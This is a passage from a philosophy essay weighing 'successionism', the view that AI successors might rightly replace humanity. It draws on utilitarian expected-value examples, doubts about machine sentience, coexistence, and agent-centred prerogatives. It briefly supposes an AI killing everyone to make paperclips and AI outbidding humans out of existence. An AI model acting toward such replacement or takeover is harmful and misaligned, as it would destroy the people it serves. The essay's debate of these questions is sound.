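The reporter is also dissatisfied with humanists, such as Pope Leo, who would use technology to cure disease but not to augment our species. Human beings have always changed, partly through their own actions, and farming even altered the shape of our jaws. So a humanist has to say which changes would continue humanity and which would end it, because defending the species as it now is isn't enough. But she can accept that humanity will change without accepting its replacement, just as a woman can expect to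 be a very different person at seventy and still object if somebody else takes her place at forty.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the New York meeting that AI could remain a tool. Sutton had argued in 2023 that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and if those systems have interests, he is right. But this counts against Carson's view only if people build such systems. If the machines have no interests, using them as tools wrongs nobody, and no one would gain if we let them replace us. If a certain design would give them interests, people can choose not to build it. A utilitarian who wants as much good as possible will regret the happy lives that never begin, but no machine will suffer in servitude.

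Some opponents try to explain why successionism appeals to people who work on AI. According to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the risks of AI are painful to think about, and people can relieve that pain by seeing replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. The writer David A. Price calls the industry's more contented figures "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Shiller, in turn, attributes opposition to replacement to a bias that creatures attached to their own existence have towards their own species, as they do towards their own sex or race. Both explanations could hold whether or not the views they explain are true, so neither helps much in deciding who is right.

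### Successors who might feel nothing

The successors' lives may contain no good at all, so the expected value of replacement depends on how likely they are to contain some. In an example with invented numbers, a human future is worth 1, and a future of artificial successors is worth 10 if they are sentient (able to feel pleasure and pain) and 0 if they are not. Replacement then has a higher expected value than the human future only if the probability that the successors are sentient is above 0.1. At a probability of 0.2, the expected value of replacement is 2, and at 0.05 it is 0.5.

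These numbers leave out successors who are sentient and miserable. The probability of sentience could still be 0.2, but one in four of the futures with sentient successors might be as bad as the others are good, worth −10. The expected value of replacement would then fall from 2 to 1, eliminating its advantage.

Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect happy successors. He expects power to go to the most intelligent beings, but those beings may not feel anything. *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) contrasts two extremes. In one, AI systems and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, build monuments to the great robots of the past and remember us fondly. In the other, a machine that has no consciousness and was designed to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. In both, something more intelligent than us succeeds us. A utilitarian might welcome the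 first outcome, but she has as much reason as anyone to prevent the second.

Shiller agrees that one can reasonably doubt whether artificial minds would be conscious, or whether we could ever know. He warns that people who rely on this doubt do not answer the moral question and may have to face it later.

But moral status may depend on something other than consciousness. In a December 2025 interview published by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen describes a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint impression of brightness. It is conscious but has no pleasures, pains or wishes, and he is inclined to think it has no moral claim on us. He also discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's "Vulcans", who think and pursue aims but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Mogensen thinks it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. He argues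 that beings with desires might matter even if they were not conscious. The capacity to direct one's own life might also be enough for a being to matter, even if nothing could benefit or harm it, but he suspects that this capacity requires consciousness.

Each case is a problem for the argument from impartiality. A galaxy full of sea-floor creatures would be hardly more worth having than an empty one, so Faggella's flame could spread far without doing anyone any good. The Vulcans might have a right not to be killed, but if pleasure is the only ultimate good, as Sidgwick held, their civilisation would contain no good and he would have no reason to make way for it. We can't tell how much good a being's life adds to the world from the fact that it has claims on us once it exists.

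Mogensen also raises the possibility that there is no fact of the matter about whether a machine feels pain. A man might see deer as blurred shapes on a distant mountainside every morning and think, "It's one of those again." If one morning he sees a robot deer and thinks the same, there may be no answer to whether his thought is true, because he never settled whether "those" meant deer or anything that looked like them from his cabin. Our concepts of our own feelings may be similarly unsettled. If so, the 0.2 in the example is not the probability of a fact that scientists may one day discover. People who made way for machines would partly be deciding what to count as pain, which would be a strange basis for ending humanity.

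### Room for both

Even with a probability of 0.2, replacement wins only because the example allows just two outcomes. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds whose claims to resources might be far stronger than any human's, partly because they could be mass-produced and benefit so much collectively. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a compromise in which the digital minds get the vast majority of resources and humans keep some. Both groups might accept this, because a world with such minds would produce far more than one without them.

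If human beings kept a tenth of the resources and the value of a human future fell in proportion, the human part would be worth 0.1. The successors' part would have an expected value of 1.8 at a 0.2 probability of sentience. Coexistence would then be worth 1.9, slightly less than replacement. But people do not need most of a galaxy to live well. If a tenth of a very large total preserved 0.8 of the value of a human future, coexistence would be worth 2.6 at the same probability. At a probability of 0.05 it would be worth 1.25, more than either the human future or replacement. With these figures, coexistence is the best of the three whenever the probability of sentience is between about 0.02 and 0.8.

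Above 0.8, a strict utilitarian would have to give the successors the last tenth as well. If everybody were certain that the successors were sentient and happy, replacement would be worth 10 and coexistence 9.8. Shiller's principle would not require replacement even then, because he asks us to make way only for a *great* improvement, and a gain of 2 per cent is not one. He also says that keeping a token number of people in small communities would be consistent with the spirit of his proposal. It is therefore much easier to argue for sharing the world generously than for leaving it.

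Coexistence may not be possible. David Duvenaud helped run a workshop on life after AI matches people at most kinds of work. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario in which human interests are respected. If he is right, people have a reason not to build such AI until somebody does. A utilitarian can also reach this conclusion, which differs from accepting replacement.

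Waiting also has value because people cannot undo replacement. If they could find out in time whether the successors would be sentient, they would accept replacement only if the answer was yes. With a 0.2 probability of sentience, the expected value of waiting would be 2.8 (a 0.2 chance of 10 and a 0.8 chance of 1), against 2 for going ahead at once. Waiting a century would lose some value by delaying good lives, but a century is a small part of a future that might last for millions of years. Mogensen's doubt is more serious, because waiting would teach people nothing if there were no fact about whether the successors would be sentient.

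People could also give up control without ceasing to exist. An essay from the research group Forethought argues for handing many high-stakes moral decisions to AI, provided that both the AI and the handoff are of the right kind. Faggella's definition of a worthy successor likewise concerns who determines the future, and someone could accept it and still expect her grandchildren to be alive. But her grandchildren would depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge.

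### The people now alive

An impartial judge must count what replacement would do to more than eight billion living people. Killing them would cause terror and pain and take away the rest of their lives. *Should The Future Be Human?* imagines an alien fleet on its way to exterminate us and bets that even Larry Page would take our side. It says this would not be speciesism, just as a Native American was not racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. It appeals to rights to life, liberty and property, and is most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not use force.

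Such rights are not basic for a utilitarian, who counts deaths as losses that larger gains can outweigh. If the successors' future were worth a million times as much as the lives of everyone now living, she would count replacement as a large net gain. She does have practical reasons for refusing. Beings prepared to kill billions are unlikely to build a kind and happy civilisation. She may also think, for the reasons Railton and Parfit gave, that it is better for people to be loyal to humanity than ready to give it up. Both reasons would weaken if her evidence about the successors improved.

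### Preferring, helping and standing aside

"Accepting" replacement can mean merely thinking that it would be better, helping to bring it about, or declining to prevent it. An astronomer might think that the galaxy would be better with happier minds in it and no human beings. She might still refuse to help build those minds, and might leave her savings to a campaign against them.

If people ought to accept whatever outcome is best, the astronomer is inconsistent. Under what Williams called negative responsibility, she is as responsible for what she fails to prevent as for what she does, so her judgment about the best outcome settles what she should do in every role, apart from the downsides of her efforts. Someone who rejects this doctrine can agree with her about the galaxy without deciding whether she should help, oppose or do nothing. Successionists often move quickly from a claim about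 which future would be better to a claim about what people should do, and Sidgwick's critics can object to that step without disputing any claim about the machines.

Sutton mostly recommends standing aside. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and that people would do better to attend to their own goals and families. Williams might have agreed with the advice about goals and families. But the people who build the successors are also deciding how everyone's future will go, so the charge of aggression applies at least as well to them. Sutton added that change should be voluntary, which supports refusing replacement if most people do not want it.

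### Integrity when others do the work

Ruth is an engineer at a company whose next system will probably replace human beings within two generations. Her manager asks her to finish one part of it. If she refuses, the work will go to a colleague who is eager for humanity to disappear and will take fewer precautions. A utilitarian who thinks replacement would be good may tell Ruth to do the work, and so may one who thinks it would be bad, because her care would reduce the danger.

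She is in the same position as George, and Williams's objection supports her refusal as it supported his. She does not want to help end humanity, and she can refuse without first proving that a human future would be better.

The objection helps Ruth much less once she has resigned. Her colleague finishes the system without using her to do it. Williams's argument does not show that the colleague acts wrongly, since he may identify with his cause as deeply as she does with hers. Nor does it show that she may break in and destroy the servers. Her integrity still has some bearing, because if somebody tells her to stay at home and keep quiet, she can complain that they are asking her to step aside from a commitment. But that complaint is about what others may demand of Ruth, and it does not give her neighbours a claim to survive.

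She may still have excellent reasons to resist. Her love of humanity is one, on Williams's account of reasons as much as on anyone else's. She would then be acting because humanity matters to her. If she resisted to preserve her integrity instead, she would invite the accusation of self-indulgence that Williams worked hard to answer.

### A prerogative for eight billion people

In 1982, Scheffler replied to consequentialists by proposing an "agent-centred prerogative", a permission to give one's own interests and projects more weight than they have impartially. In simplified form, a person may decline to bring about the best outcome as long as others lose no more than M times what she would have to give up. M is a number greater than 1, and Scheffler did not say how large it should be. If M is 100, a woman who would lose 50 units by making way for the successors may refuse as long as others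 would lose no more than 5,000 units as a result. If they would lose more, she must make way.

A large number of successors could easily lose more than that. If they lost a trillion units in total, she could refuse only if M were at least 20 billion. With M that high, she could also refuse to give up one unit of comfort so that others gain 20 billion, and nobody thinks morality allows that much partiality. So one person's prerogative does not permit her to refuse when the stakes are very large.

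But she would not be the only person to lose something. If eight billion people each lost 50 units, humanity would lose 400 billion, and 100 times that is 40 trillion. If people could pool their prerogatives, they could refuse replacement when the successors stood to gain a trillion units.

Whether they may do this depends on who is deciding. Suppose Ruth alone can stop the project by pressing a button. Scheffler's permission lets her multiply only her own loss. She can count 5,000 for herself and nearly 400 billion for everyone else. The total is far short of a trillion, so she is not permitted to press it.

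A vote is different, because each voter can refuse on her own behalf. If the voters share responsibility for the successors' loss equally, each is responsible for 125 units, well within the 5,000 that her prerogative allows. The successors would lose two and a half times what humanity kept, and a permission that never covered so small a ratio would be of little use to anyone. Pooling seems legitimate in this case, because nobody claims extra weight for losses that are not her own.

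Pooling prerogatives has limits. The accountant who cares only about the total amount of good would lose nothing by making way, so he contributes nothing to the pool. Human beings who would never be born contribute nothing either. Advocates who talk about filling the galaxy also have far more than a trillion units in mind. If the successors stood to gain a hundred million trillion units, their loss would be 250 million times humanity's, and a pooled prerogative would fail as completely as a single person's.

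A defender of humanity might do better to deny that beings who never come to exist lose anything. If she is right, refusing replacement deprives them of nothing, and nobody needs a prerogative to refuse. But if they do lose something, no prerogative of a reasonable size will justify refusing once their numbers become astronomical. The prerogative therefore matters mostly when the successors' gain is real but not vast.

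It also places no limit on the means people use. A man who could keep his house only by destroying some successors already living nearby might be allowed to inflict a loss of 5,000 on them to save himself 50. Ruling this out requires adding an agent-centred restriction, a ban on doing a certain kind of act even to prevent more acts of that kind.

### Killing and dying out

An absolute restriction on killing forbids anyone to exterminate humanity, however good the successors' lives would be. Because it applies whatever the stakes, it gives people more protection than the prerogative does. It would also forbid humans to kill existing sentient successors to take back the planet. Utilitarians do not accept the restriction as basic, but they can explain why other people do without appealing to human prejudice.

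The restriction does not apply to a species that stops having children. Shiller imagines a peaceful ending of this sort, in which each generation is smaller than the one before, or people raise artificial offspring instead of their own, and the last people have their successors for company. If people did not mind, this would be a much smaller sacrifice than any replacement that involved killing. Those whose projects depend on later human generations would mind, as Scheffler argued, and how far artificial heirs could console them would depend on the project. Shiller asks people to make way only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, so he has to count that loss as part of it.

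His safeguards also make the plan hard to complete. He rules out force and says that nobody should be barred from having natural children. If nine people in ten took his advice and the rest had large families, humanity would shrink for a generation and then begin to grow again, unless the children of those families took the advice too. To finish the replacement, someone would have to stop the remaining people from having children, and their extinction would no longer be voluntary. A majority vote like the midwife's would not mean that everyone had consented, because the outvoted minority would still want children.

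Displacement lies between killing and dying out. Successors might earn more than people could and gradually outbid them for land and electricity, until few people could afford children. No one would have killed anyone or held a vote, and every sale would have been voluntary. A utilitarian who thought the successors' lives better than ours might object only to the poverty of the last human generations. Someone loyal to humanity would want laws to prevent displacement, perhaps by reserving land for people. If the successors were sentient, she would have to justify those laws to them too.
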